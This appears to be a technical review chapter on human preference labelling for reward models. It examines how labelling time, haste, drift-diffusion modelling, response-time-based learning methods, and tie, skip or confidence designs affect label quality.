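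But the answers meant to be better were also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The lawyers may have been using length as a shortcut, or the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on such shortcuts.

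The timings support that suspicion. The published differences in length imply that a typical answer was roughly 1,500 words long, which takes about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute. Each lawyer judged three pairs made from the same three answers, so someone who read everything would have read two new answers for the first pair, one for the second and none for the third. A median below two minutes therefore suggests that many lawyers skimmed. An experienced lawyer may skim well but could easily miss a subtle error in the middle of a document.

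Individual labellers also differ widely in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the ratings. The researchers kept this annotator's work as valid, noting that the pace was steady and showed no sign of erratic rushing, although someone who skimmed every story would also have a steady pace.

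Ma and colleagues logged how long people listened to each clip in their dataset of AI-generated music, and found that people often decided before the clip had finished. The median listening time was 13.5 seconds, including any replays, while the median clip lasted 30.0 seconds. Listening time correlated only weakly with clip length (0.279), so clip length accounted for about 8% of the variation in listening time.

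Ma and colleagues conclude that labellers adapted their effort to the difficulty of each example. Listening times alone cannot establish this, because some labellers' impatience could produce the same pattern. Stopping early also limits what a label can measure. The instructions asked labellers to consider how a piece develops and included a sample comment about an unstable rhythm 20 seconds into a clip, which a labeller who stopped after 13.5 seconds would have missed.

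### Taking in the material, deciding and time limits

A reported time per comparison may include the time taken to absorb the material as well as to decide, and sometimes other work too. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) reports an average of 148.1 seconds per pair of charts. The study's ten volunteers first rated each chart separately for readability, precision and appearance, then saw the two side by side and chose. The final choice may have taken a small part of that time.

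In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight participants took an average of 10.16 seconds to rate how well a caption matched an image, 9.45 seconds to choose between two captioned images, and 9.52 seconds to choose between two captions for the same image. Comparing two captioned images requires about twice as much looking and reading as rating one, so if the participants did all of it, they must have spent less time deciding. For example, if it takes four seconds to take in one image and its caption, the decision took about six seconds for a rating and one and a half for a comparison.

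The total time was nearly the same, however, and only five of the eight participants were faster at comparing captioned images than at rating them. Comparing saved much more time in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), where five participants judging paintings took 10.71 seconds per comparison and 27.28 seconds per rating. But the correlation between participants' judgements was 30% lower for comparisons, so quick labels can be less consistent even when the task feels easier. In Zhao and colleagues' larger study of Chinese paintings, by contrast, experts agreed more when they compared.

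Bethi and colleagues also found that comparisons of abstract paintings took 13.89 seconds, against 7.53 seconds for paintings of recognisable scenes. There is no obvious reason why abstract paintings should take longer to look at, so much of the gap is probably because it is harder to choose between them. Each figure comes from five people judging five pairs, which is too few for a precise estimate.

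A time limit is different again, because the organiser sets it in advance and it may not affect how long people take. Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, about ten times the median time for a comparison, so the limit probably put little pressure on most of them. Their results come from lawyers who chose to work quickly, and might have been different if the lawyers had been made to stop after two minutes.

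### What a time budget buys

The labour needed for a dataset is

hours = (number of labels × seconds per label) / 3,600.

Labelling 5,000 pairs once each takes about 5.6 hours at 4 seconds per label and about 167 hours at 2 minutes per label. Split among a panel of five, that is just over an hour per person at the faster pace and most of a working week at the slower one. If every pair needs three labels, these times triple.

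| Task | Time per comparison | Hours for 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips | 4 seconds (middle of the reported range) | 5.6 |
| Captions for the same image | 9.5 seconds (mean) | 13 |
| Paintings | 10.7 seconds (mean) | 15 |
| Music clips, listening only | 46 seconds (mean for two clips) | 63 |
| Legal documents | 115 seconds (median) | 160 |
| Long answers to difficult queries | 419 seconds (without outliers) | 582 |

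The cost depends on who does the work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. At the same wage, 167 hours would cost about $1,200. Yang and colleagues valued the time of most of their lawyers at $125 an hour. At that rate, 167 hours would cost nearly $21,000.

A budget should use the mean time, because a few very slow comparisons can add many hours without changing the median. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgements, not counting 56 records of more than 30 minutes each that the researchers left out. If every comparison and rubric score had taken its median time, the total would have been about 170 hours. The table's figure of 160 hours for legal documents is therefore probably too low.

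A developer can collect more labels if each one takes less time, which can compensate for some loss of accuracy. Suppose that a labeller is right 84% of the time after two minutes and 75% of the time after 40 seconds. Three 40-second labels take as long as one two-minute label, and a majority vote of the three is also right 84% of the time if the errors are independent. But voting won't help if hurried labellers all favour the longer answer. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how accuracy changes with time and whether hurried labellers are more likely to make the same mistakes.

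### What happens when someone else sets the time

The preference studies above mostly recorded how long people chose to take. A quick answer might come from an easy pair or a careless labeller, and a slow one from a hard pair, a careful labeller or an interruption. In Yang and colleagues' study, 70.8% of comparisons in the slower half of the evaluations matched the intended order, compared with 64.9% in the faster half. Extra time may have helped, but more careful lawyers may also have worked more slowly.

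In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered questions about what appeared in videos. Those who spent longer had slightly higher recall (a correlation of 0.227), meaning they reported a larger share of the things present. Time had almost no correlation (0.036) with precision, the share of their reports that were correct. These workers also set their own pace, so the correlations do not show what would happen if a fast worker slowed down.

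Observed times can be misleading when setting a time limit. Suppose a careful labeller takes 20 seconds on easy pairs and is right on 95% of them, but takes 60 seconds on hard pairs and is right on 65%. A careless labeller takes 10 seconds on every pair and is right on 60%. Accuracy is highest for the comparisons that took 20 seconds, but this doesn't justify a 20-second limit, because the figures don't show how accurate the careful labeller would be on a hard pair after 20 seconds.

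Experiments that randomly assign people to different time limits avoid this problem. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 30 crowd workers into three equal groups and asked them to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs, choosing from ten breeds. Each photograph appeared for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, followed by a rapid series of other images to discourage further mental processing of it. Workers could take as long as they liked to pick a breed, so the experiment limited only their viewing time.

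The workers had first studied examples of every breed and correctly identified at least 27 of 30 photographs without a time limit. In the main test, the time limit affected accuracy less as viewing time increased. Some photographs remained difficult under a limit, but combining several workers' answers preserved the quality of the labels and helped identify images that needed more time. Workers performed consistently throughout the task, and their questionnaire answers suggested they preferred shorter limits. Each group had only ten workers, so differences between individuals could have affected the comparison between groups.

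Short limits can improve judgements. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared several kinds of time constraint with no constraint. They measured quality by agreement with editors' judgements. Limits improved overall quality, possibly because a deadline keeps people focused, and the best results came with 25–30 seconds for each topic and document. A limit can also be too tight. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which slight time pressure improved students' reading comprehension and heavy pressure reduced it.

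Neither result shows what time limit would suit comparisons of chatbot answers. A dog has a definite breed, and a document's opening lines may reveal whether it is on the right topic, but a labeller may have to read a long chatbot answer to the end and check its claims elsewhere to discover that it is worse than the other answer. Researchers could test different limits by giving the same pairs to randomly chosen groups of labellers, each with a different limit, and checking the labels against slower expert judgements or errors planted in the answers. If they measured only agreement, a limit that led everyone to choose the longer answer could look like an improvement.

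## What hurry does to a choice, and what response time reveals

The drift-diffusion model, which grew out of Roger Ratcliff's 1978 theory of memory retrieval, is a standard mathematical model in psychology of how people trade speed against accuracy when they choose between two options. It predicts both the choice and the time it takes. Its formula for the choice is the same as the Bradley-Terry rule, so it can show how a labeller's haste alters the scores a reward model learns.

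### How the drift-diffusion model works

A labeller choosing between outputs A and B first spends time taking in the material. Psychologists call this non-decision time, because the labeller has not yet begun to weigh the outputs.

Evidence then accumulates from a starting value of 0. Impressions favouring A raise the total, and those favouring B lower it. The total moves at an average rate v, which represents the strength of the labeller's preference for A, but it also wanders at random. The labeller chooses A if the total reaches the upper boundary, +a, and B if it reaches the lower boundary, −a. The distance a represents caution, since a careful labeller waits for more evidence than a hurried one.

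With unit noise, the variance of the total grows by 1 for each unit of time. If A is the better option and v is positive, the chance of choosing it is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)),

and the mean decision time is

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av).

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is 0, the mean time is a².

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry rule with a score difference of 2av. A reward model trained on choices alone can therefore learn only the product of preference strength and caution. A strong preference judged hastily and a weak one judged carefully can produce the same pattern of choices.

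Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a proof that shows where the rule comes from. Write z = 1 for a choice of A and z = −1 for a choice of B. The probability density of making choice z at time t is

½ × f(t) × exp(avz − v²t/2),

where f(t) is the density of decision times when v is 0. The choice appears only in the term avz, so the odds of A against B are exp(av) / exp(−av), or exp(2av), at every value of t.

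So choice and response time are independent once v and a are fixed. If one labeller judged the same pair many times with the same caution, wrong answers would take as long on average as right ones, and discarding the slow answers would not make the rest more accurate. Slow answers are less accurate across a whole dataset because close pairs produce both slow answers and errors.

### What haste does to the scores

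Halving a labeller's caution has these effects on a close pair and a clear one:

| Pair | Caution (a) | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Score difference (2av) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (v = 0.5) | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Close (v = 0.5) | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Clear (v = 2) | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 4 |
| Clear (v = 2) | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 | 2 |

On the close pair, the hurried labeller saves about three quarters of the decision time but loses 11 percentage points of accuracy. Using the saved time for extra votes does not make up for this loss. Three hurried labellers would take 0.73 units of time in total, and their majority would be right 68% of the time. A single labeller who took 0.73 units on average would be right 71% of the time, and only one person would have to read the outputs.

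Haste also shrinks the preference strength that a reward model infers, because halving a halves every score difference. If all labellers hurry equally on all pairs, the outputs keep their order but their scores lie closer together. Halving a on every pair has the same effect on the ideal policy described earlier as doubling β, the penalty for departing from the original model. Uneven haste is worse, because if labellers halve their caution only when the outputs are long, a given difference in quality between two long outputs will look half as large as the same difference between two short ones.

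The rate v describes the labeller's preference, which may not match the quality the developer cares about. Suppose that neat formatting makes a labeller tend to prefer the worse output, so that v is −0.5, where positive values favour the better output. The labeller picks the better output 38% of the time with a = 0.5 and 27% with a = 1, so more caution makes the answers more consistent but less valid.

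The standard model also keeps v constant throughout a decision, but a serious error late in a long answer can reverse the direction of the evidence. Haste can then reduce accuracy by more than these formulas predict.

### A fixed deadline

The formulas so far describe labellers who decide for themselves when they have seen enough. Now suppose that the organiser stops every decision at time T, and the labeller picks whichever option the evidence favours at that moment. The total then follows a normal distribution with mean vT and standard deviation √T, so the chance of a correct choice is

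accuracy = Φ(v√T),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

With T = 1, accuracy is 69% on the close pair and 98% on the clear one. With T = 0.25, it is 60% and 84%. Doubling v√T for a given pair takes four times as long because of the square root.

Labellers use time more efficiently when they choose when to stop than when they must all stop at a fixed time. On the close pair, accuracy is 68% if everyone spends exactly 0.92 units, compared with 73% if labellers pace themselves and average 0.92 units. Self-paced labellers do better because they stop early when the evidence is lopsided and continue when it is balanced. In practice, most time limits allow early answers, so they cut off only the slower decisions.

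Here T covers only the time left for deciding. If labellers need 100 seconds to read two answers and the organiser lowers the limit from 120 seconds to 105, the time for deciding falls by three quarters, from 20 seconds to 5, even though the limit is only 12.5% shorter. If 20 seconds corresponds to one unit of T, accuracy on the close pair drops from 69% to 60%. Labellers who skim to save their deciding time would instead miss some of the evidence.

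### Why a quick answer can indicate a strong preference

Among equally cautious people, those with stronger preferences decide faster, so decision times can reveal differences that are hard to see in their choices. With a = 1, a labeller picks the better option 98.2% of the time when v is 2 and 99.97% of the time when v is 4. Telling these rates apart would take many repeated choices, but the mean decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25.

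Response time adds little information when preferences are weak. As v rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of correct choices rises from 62% to 73%, while the mean response time falls only from 0.98 to 0.92.

Dividing the average choice by the average time combines the two kinds of information. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av), so

average choice / average time = v / a.

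On the clear pair with a = 1, the average choice is 0.964 and the average response time is 0.482. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, the true value of v.

Differences in caution can make response time a misleading guide to preference strength. A hurried labeller (a = 0.5) takes 0.24 units on average over the close pair, almost the same as a careful labeller (a = 1) takes over a pair with v = 4. Yet the hurried labeller is right 62% of the time and the careful one almost always. Halving a also halves the preference strength estimated by a model trained on choices (2av), but doubles the strength estimated by a method that uses the ratio (v/a).

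Enough repeated answers from one person can separate caution (a) from strength of preference (v). The hurried labeller's 62% accuracy implies that av is 0.25, and the ratio shows that v/a is 1. Multiplying the two gives v² = 0.25, so v and a are both 0.5. Most preference datasets lack the repeated answers that this calculation needs.

### Putting the ratio to work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built an early learning method on the ratio. Their system is designed to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. It describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, and models the person's liking for an option as a weighted sum of its features, with weights it has to learn.

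The algorithm divides the available time into phases. In each phase it does the following:

1. It chooses a mix of questions that would best distinguish the remaining options.
2. It asks those questions until the time for the phase runs out, and records each choice and decision time.
3. For each question, it divides the average choice by the average time, then fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.
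4. It ranks the options by estimated liking and eliminates those at the bottom.

The process repeats until one option remains. The time budget matters because close questions take longer to answer. A system that learns only from choices gets little information from clear questions, which favours asking close ones, but fewer of those fit in the budget.

Using response times as well as choices could help considerably when preferences are strong. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the weight that a choice-only method can give to a question falls about 53-fold as preference strength, v, rises from 2 to 4 with the decision threshold, a, held at 1. The corresponding weight for their combined method falls only by about half if all questions are equally clear.

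They tested the algorithm on three datasets of human choices and response times, but the times used were simulated. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and generated new answers from it. The algorithm was consistently less likely to pick the wrong favourite when it used response times. A variant of the formula that solves for v separately, as in the calculation above, did not perform well as consistently.

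The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these tests show how well the algorithm works if the model is right, but not how closely real people follow that model.

### Pairs that people judge only once

Li and colleagues' ratio requires an average response time for each question, but most RLHF datasets contain only one answer to most pairs. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) therefore predicts the average time for each pair from the features of its outputs.

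Here r is the difference in reward between the two outputs, Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the observed decision time and t is the predicted average time. With a = 1, the average choice equals r × t. Estimating r by minimising (Y − r × t)² makes the estimate directly sensitive to any error in t. If t is 10% too high, the estimate of r is about 9% too low.

Their solution starts with a rough reward estimate r₀, which can come from an ordinary reward model trained on choices. The final model then minimises

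(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

Rearranging the expression inside the brackets gives Y − T × r₀ − t × (r − r₀). The predicted time now multiplies only the gap between the final estimate and the rough one. If that gap is small, a moderate error in the predicted time has little effect. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error of a choice-only method can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with their loss grows only polynomially. They also derive error bounds for more flexible models, including neural networks.

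Their experiments again used simulated response times. In the most realistic one, they took images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, treated an existing reward model's scores as the true preferences, and simulated both the choices and the response times. The new loss gave more accurate rewards than either the choice-only loss or the simpler loss with predicted times.

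### Labellers who want different things

Response times could also help when labellers disagree about what they want. Suppose 75% of people slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 25% strongly prefer B (v = −2), all with a = 1. A wins 55% of the choices, but the average of v is −0.125, which favours B. A reward model trained on anonymous choices is fitted only to the 55%, so it would favour A.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the average preference without knowing who gave which answer, even if each person answers only once. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, then average the results. They prove that only one smooth weighting function makes the expected result equal v for every v. For a = 1, the weight is 3.0 for an answer at 0.25 units of time, 1.0 at 0.5 and 0.16 at 1.

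The formula requires the value of a, which they estimate from the quickest answers. Even a strong preference has little time to affect a very quick decision, so the frequency of such answers depends mainly on how close the boundaries are.

In simulations, the choice-only method's error stopped falling as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. The paper also used real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay, to estimate the group's average trade-off between amount and delay from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target (where 1 means an identical direction) was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without. Both are very close to 1, so the practical gain was small.

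Under this weighting, an accidental click at 0.1 units of time would receive a weight of 9, more than 50 times that of an answer at 1 unit. Random clicks would mostly add noise, but a labeller who instantly picks the longer answer every time would pull the average towards longer answers. The method also treats naturally fast people as if they cared more. A developer who adopts it has to accept that speed measures intensity in the same way for everyone and that more intense preferences should count for more.

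Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a preference model adapt to new people. The model takes a few of a new group's choices as examples and predicts the next one without retraining. They tested it on simulated data and on real choices and response times from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples, it correctly predicted 70.5% of choices by people unlike those in its training data when it used response times, and 63.1% when it did not.

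### When response time measures something else

The food and money experiments involved simple choices with little to read. With two chatbot answers, response time may depend more on the length of the text, an interruption or the labeller's reading speed than on the strength of the preference. The methods deal with these influences in different ways:

| Method | Response times tested | Reading time | Differences between people |
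|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated from models of real people | Assumes a fixed, known amount for each person | Fits each person separately |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Treats it as known in the main analysis | Assumes one reward function and one level of caution |
| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated, and real for money choices | Omits it from the main method and discusses an adjustment | Allows different preferences but assumes equal caution |
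| Sun and colleagues | Simulated, and real for food choices | Omits it | Groups people who share preferences |

Li and colleagues found that ignoring non-decision time made almost no difference in their simulations, but this would not hold if reading took up most of the response time. Suppose reading adds 10 units to every decision. The ratio of average choice to average time is then 0.0920 for v = 2 and 0.0975 for v = 4, so a preference twice as strong looks only 6% stronger. Differences in text length between pairs could easily hide a gap that small. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the non-decision time may depend on the text.

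A labeller who answers the phone halfway through a comparison will appear to have a weak preference, because the interruption lengthens the response time. Li and colleagues warn that attention varies among crowd workers, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. Sawarni and colleagues propose a version of their loss that caps very long times, which limits the effect of a single interruption. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to collect reliably.

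### Ranking times within comparable groups

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume only that quicker answers tend to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeller on texts of similar length. This is a weaker assumption than the other methods make. They use only the order of the response times, so an answer delayed ten minutes by an interruption has no more effect than one that was the slowest in its group by a second.

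The method sorts each group from quickest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps between the chosen and rejected outputs to comparisons nearer the top. For a quick comparison with gap g₁ and a slow one with gap g₂, the probability of the observed ranking is

[exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1)] × [exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator comes from an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking. This item pushes both gaps to be positive, so that the model also learns which output won. The ranking has a probability of 42% if the gaps are 1.7 and 0.5, and 17% if they are swapped. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

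Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on simulated response times, using five groups of comparisons with different typical speeds to imitate fast and slow labellers. ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match a standard reward model. On data from a drift-diffusion process, it predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the standard model. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when the researchers ignored the groups and ranked all the times together, so comparing times across fast and slow labellers was worse than not using times at all.

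They then tried real response times from MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot answers that Jha used to compare crowdworkers with experts. They compared times only when the labeller was the same and the texts fell in the same one of eight length ranges. As a control, they trained another model on random rankings. On new pairs from MultiPref, accuracy was 70.9% for the standard model, 72.4% with real times and 72.2% with random rankings, so the gain probably came from the training method and not from the times.

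On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, the model trained with real response times scored 47.2, compared with 47.7 for the one trained with random rankings and 52.6 for the standard model. The ranking method did not cause the low score, because it scored 55.6 when the researchers ranked comparisons by how much four labellers agreed. Ranking them by labellers' stated strength of preference gave a score of 53.2, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the standard model.

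Response time tracked text length much more closely than preference strength, which helps explain the failure. For a typical labeller, its correlation was 0.47 with length but only −0.08 with agreement among labellers, the researchers' proxy for preference strength. Labellers agreed slightly less about longer texts, so part of even that weak correlation came from length. Grouping by length as well reduced it to −0.05.

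Agreement is an imperfect stand-in, because someone with a firm minority opinion may answer quickly on a pair that divides the panel. The recorded times also covered more than the choice, since MultiPref's labellers had to state how strong their preference was, judge several qualities and justify their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times may be more useful in datasets where people only pick a winner.

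Grouping comparisons more finely would not necessarily make response times more informative. Dividing the texts into 32 ranges of length left 42% of comparisons alone in their group, so their times went unused. A small panel helps because each member judges many pairs, which leaves more comparisons to rank within each group. But if a labeller becomes less cautious during a long session, the later answers will be quicker without the preferences being any stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues' method allows grouping by session as well as by labeller, which would reduce that problem but would not account for changes within a session.

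## Ties, skipped pairs and instructions to label only clear preferences

When a labeller cannot tell which of two outputs is better, the answers the developer allows determine what is recorded. Under forced choice, the labeller has to pick one anyway. A tie option lets the labeller record that the two are equally good. A skip option lets them decline to judge, and the developer then normally discards the pair. With a confidence scale, the labeller picks an output and states how sure they are, so the developer can later remove answers below a certainty threshold. An instruction to label only clear preferences is a skip option in which each labeller privately decides how certain to be before answering.

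### What each design puts in the data

| Design | What an unsure labeller records | What the reward model can learn from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B, perhaps at random | The same as from any other comparison, but the label is more often wrong |
| Tie option | "Equally good" | That the two scores should be close |
| Skip option | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confidence scale | A or B, with low confidence | Depends on the threshold the developer sets later |

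Christiano and colleagues let labellers call a pair a tie or skip it by answering "can't tell". They recorded a tie as half a choice of A and half a choice of B, and left skipped pairs out of the dataset. In the cross-entropy loss, a tie sets the target y to 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, a tie pushes the scores together, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 0.23, compared with 0.73 after a choice of B.

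The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips the labeller did not understand or found hard to evaluate. For the task of keeping a pendulum upright, they warned of many ties, because the pendulum had often fallen, and many "can't tells", because it was often off the screen. A single "unsure" button would have mixed these cases and hidden the useful information that two fallen pendulums are equally bad. Only the instructions for Atari games asked labellers to use "can't tell" sparingly.

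A tie also does not show whether both outputs are good or both are bad. BigCodeArena, a website where people compare AI-written programs, has a separate "Both Bad" button for this reason. Lee discarded the "Both Bad" votes along with the ordinary ties when analysing the site's data.

Forced choice can turn ties into disagreement. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models' measures of similarity match human judgement, annotators had to choose one of two options. Among pairs with several annotators, 28.8% were unanimous and 24.3% split exactly in half. We cannot tell from the choices alone how many of the evenly split pairs were ties, and when a pair has only two annotators, any disagreement is an even split.

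Developers can also combine designs. In *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model for separating sounds, evaluators rated two outputs side by side and also answered a tie-breaking question about which they preferred. The extra question raised agreement and widened the average difference between the two ratings by about 0.15 points. Evaluators may have listened harder for small differences or adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. Each item took about two minutes, twice as long as a comparison alone.

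### Why selective answers look more reliable

Suppose output A is slightly better than output B, and the difference a labeller perceives is 0.5 plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, with positive values favouring A. Under forced choice, the labeller picks A whenever the perceived difference is above 0, which gives 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones in 100 pairs. If the labeller answers only when the perceived difference is larger than 1 in either direction, they give 31 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and skip 62 pairs.

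| Certainty threshold | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Share of answers that are right | Agreement when two labellers both answer | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (forced choice) | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69% | 57% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 16 | 34 | 76% | 63% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 31 | 7 | 62 | 82% | 71% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 93 | 91% | 84% | 2.38 |

The labellers answer fewer pairs in the lower rows, but they judge no better. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes 24 wrong answers and 38 right ones. Agreement rises from 57% to 71%, but the higher figure covers only the 14% of pairs that both labellers still answer. A developer who reports agreement without coverage, the share of pairs that receive an answer, could think the panel had improved when only the threshold had changed.

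The fitted score gap is the difference that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from the answers. It nearly doubles when the threshold rises to 1, although the outputs are the same. For the ideal policy, this has roughly the same effect as halving β, the penalty for departing from the original model.

Selective answering would also reduce the number of judgements an evaluation needs, but labellers would still have to look at almost as many pairs. By Lee's rule, showing that people prefer A takes about 72 judgements when A wins 69% of them, but only about 25 when A wins 82%. Labellers would have to look at about 68 pairs to produce those 25 judgements.

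Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs, and a threshold changes their proportions. Suppose half the pairs have an average perceived difference of 0.5 and the other half an average of 2. With a threshold of 1, labellers answer 38% of the close pairs and 84% of the clear ones, so clear pairs make up 69% of the resulting dataset. Agreement rises further because the remaining pairs are easier.

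Neither a threshold nor extra caution can correct an error that labellers share. If attractive formatting makes the worse output look better by 0.5 on average, labellers who are forced to choose are right 31% of the time. With a threshold of 1, only 18% of the labels they give are right, but agreement rises from 57% to 71%.

### What happened when labellers could declare a tie

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared forced choice with a design that allowed ties. They asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query, using 12 queries with 12 pages each. Each of the 792 pairs received at least three judgements under each design. The researchers could check the workers' answers against existing grades from trained assessors for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search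 technology.

Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.498 under forced choice and 0.253 with the tie option. Workers chose the tie option in 39% of their answers. To find the source of the disagreement, Hui and Berberich merged the three possible answers into two. Kappa barely changed when they counted ties as preferences for one side (0.247) or the other (0.266). When they instead merged the two preferences and compared them with ties, kappa fell to 0.073, which means workers agreed about which pairs were ties only slightly more than expected by chance.

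The researchers concluded that some people need a larger difference than others before they state a preference. Different thresholds would produce this result, but so would noise. If all the pairs were equally close and every worker had the same threshold, who reported a tie on which pair would be random, and kappa would be about 0.

Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings gives more direct evidence that thresholds differ, because the five experts in each genre judged the same pairs. The share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across the 15 experts, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties hid real differences in quality. Part of the pattern may be statistical, since a ranking built from fewer decisive answers is usually noisier.

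Hui and Berberich also tested transitivity, which means that if people prefer page A to page B and page B to page C, they should prefer A to C. They combined the workers' answers for each pair and checked every set of three pages. Transitivity held for 96% of these sets under forced choice and 75% with the tie option. Nearly all the failures involved ties. With the tie option, transitivity held for 98% of sets without a tie, 90% of sets with one tie and 32% of sets with two or more.

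Even careful workers can produce these failures. Suppose three pages have qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and a worker needs a difference of at least 1 to state a preference. The worker will tie the first page with the second and the second with the third, but will prefer the third to the first. A developer who infers some comparisons from others to save money therefore cannot assume that two outputs are equal just because each tied with a third.

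On the 576 pairs where the TREC grades differed, the two designs gave these results:

| Design | Matched the TREC grades | Contradicted them | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 81% | 19% | – |
| Tie option | 62% | 7% | 31% |

Leaving out ties would raise the accuracy of workers who could choose a tie from 62% to 90%, just as skipping does in the worked example. If we set the average perceived difference and the threshold in that example's model to reproduce the 62% and 7%, the model predicts that workers forced to choose would be right 81% of the time, which matches the observed figure. If those workers had guessed at random on the pairs they would otherwise have called ties, they would have been right about 77% of the time. People therefore seem to have some useful information even about pairs they would call ties, but the evidence is weak because the gap is only four points and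 the pairs share many of the same pages.

The TREC assessors had given both pages the same grade in the other 216 pairs. Workers with a tie option called 60% of these pairs ties, while forced-choice workers split 47% to 53% between the two positions. If all forced choices on these tied pairs count as errors, forced choice matched TREC on 59% of all pairs, compared with 61% for the tie option. Hui and Berberich instead counted half of them as correct, which raised the forced-choice figure to 74%, and concluded that forced choice produced better labels. Its lead over the tie option comes entirely from this credit. Forced choice did better at ordering pages of different quality, but it could not identify pages of equal quality.

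The tie option saved little time. Workers spent an average of 32.4 seconds on each pair with it and 34.2 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading the pages took most of the time in both cases.

### Filtering by confidence

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers record their preference between two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. For each labeller, they set a confidence threshold above which they expected that person's labels to agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. Individual thresholds are useful because one person's "fairly sure" may be as reliable as another's "certain". The 80% target was demanding, because the researchers reached that level of agreement with one another only on the easiest pairs.

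The team used these thresholds to filter the validation data, the comparisons they used to choose the best reward model. Filtering the training data in the same way did not help, because low-confidence labels still improved the reward model, though less than high-confidence labels did. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

Under Lee's rule, detecting a preference takes about 263 labels if each favours the better output 60% of the time, and about 29 if each does so 80% of the time. A 60% label is therefore worth about a ninth of an 80% label, which is still better than nothing once the developer has paid for it. The calculation would not justify keeping low-confidence labels that mostly reflect a habit the labellers share.

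Stated confidence may also predict whether people will give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the person. The five possible answers were "much better" or "slightly better" for either reply, and "about the same". Three days later, ten of the people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

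When asked again, the labellers preferred the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the margin of error on this 15-point gap is about 22 points, so there may be no real difference. The measure also puts slight preferences at a disadvantage, because a second answer of "about the same" counted as inconsistent, and a labeller with a slight preference needs to change their mind only a little to give it.

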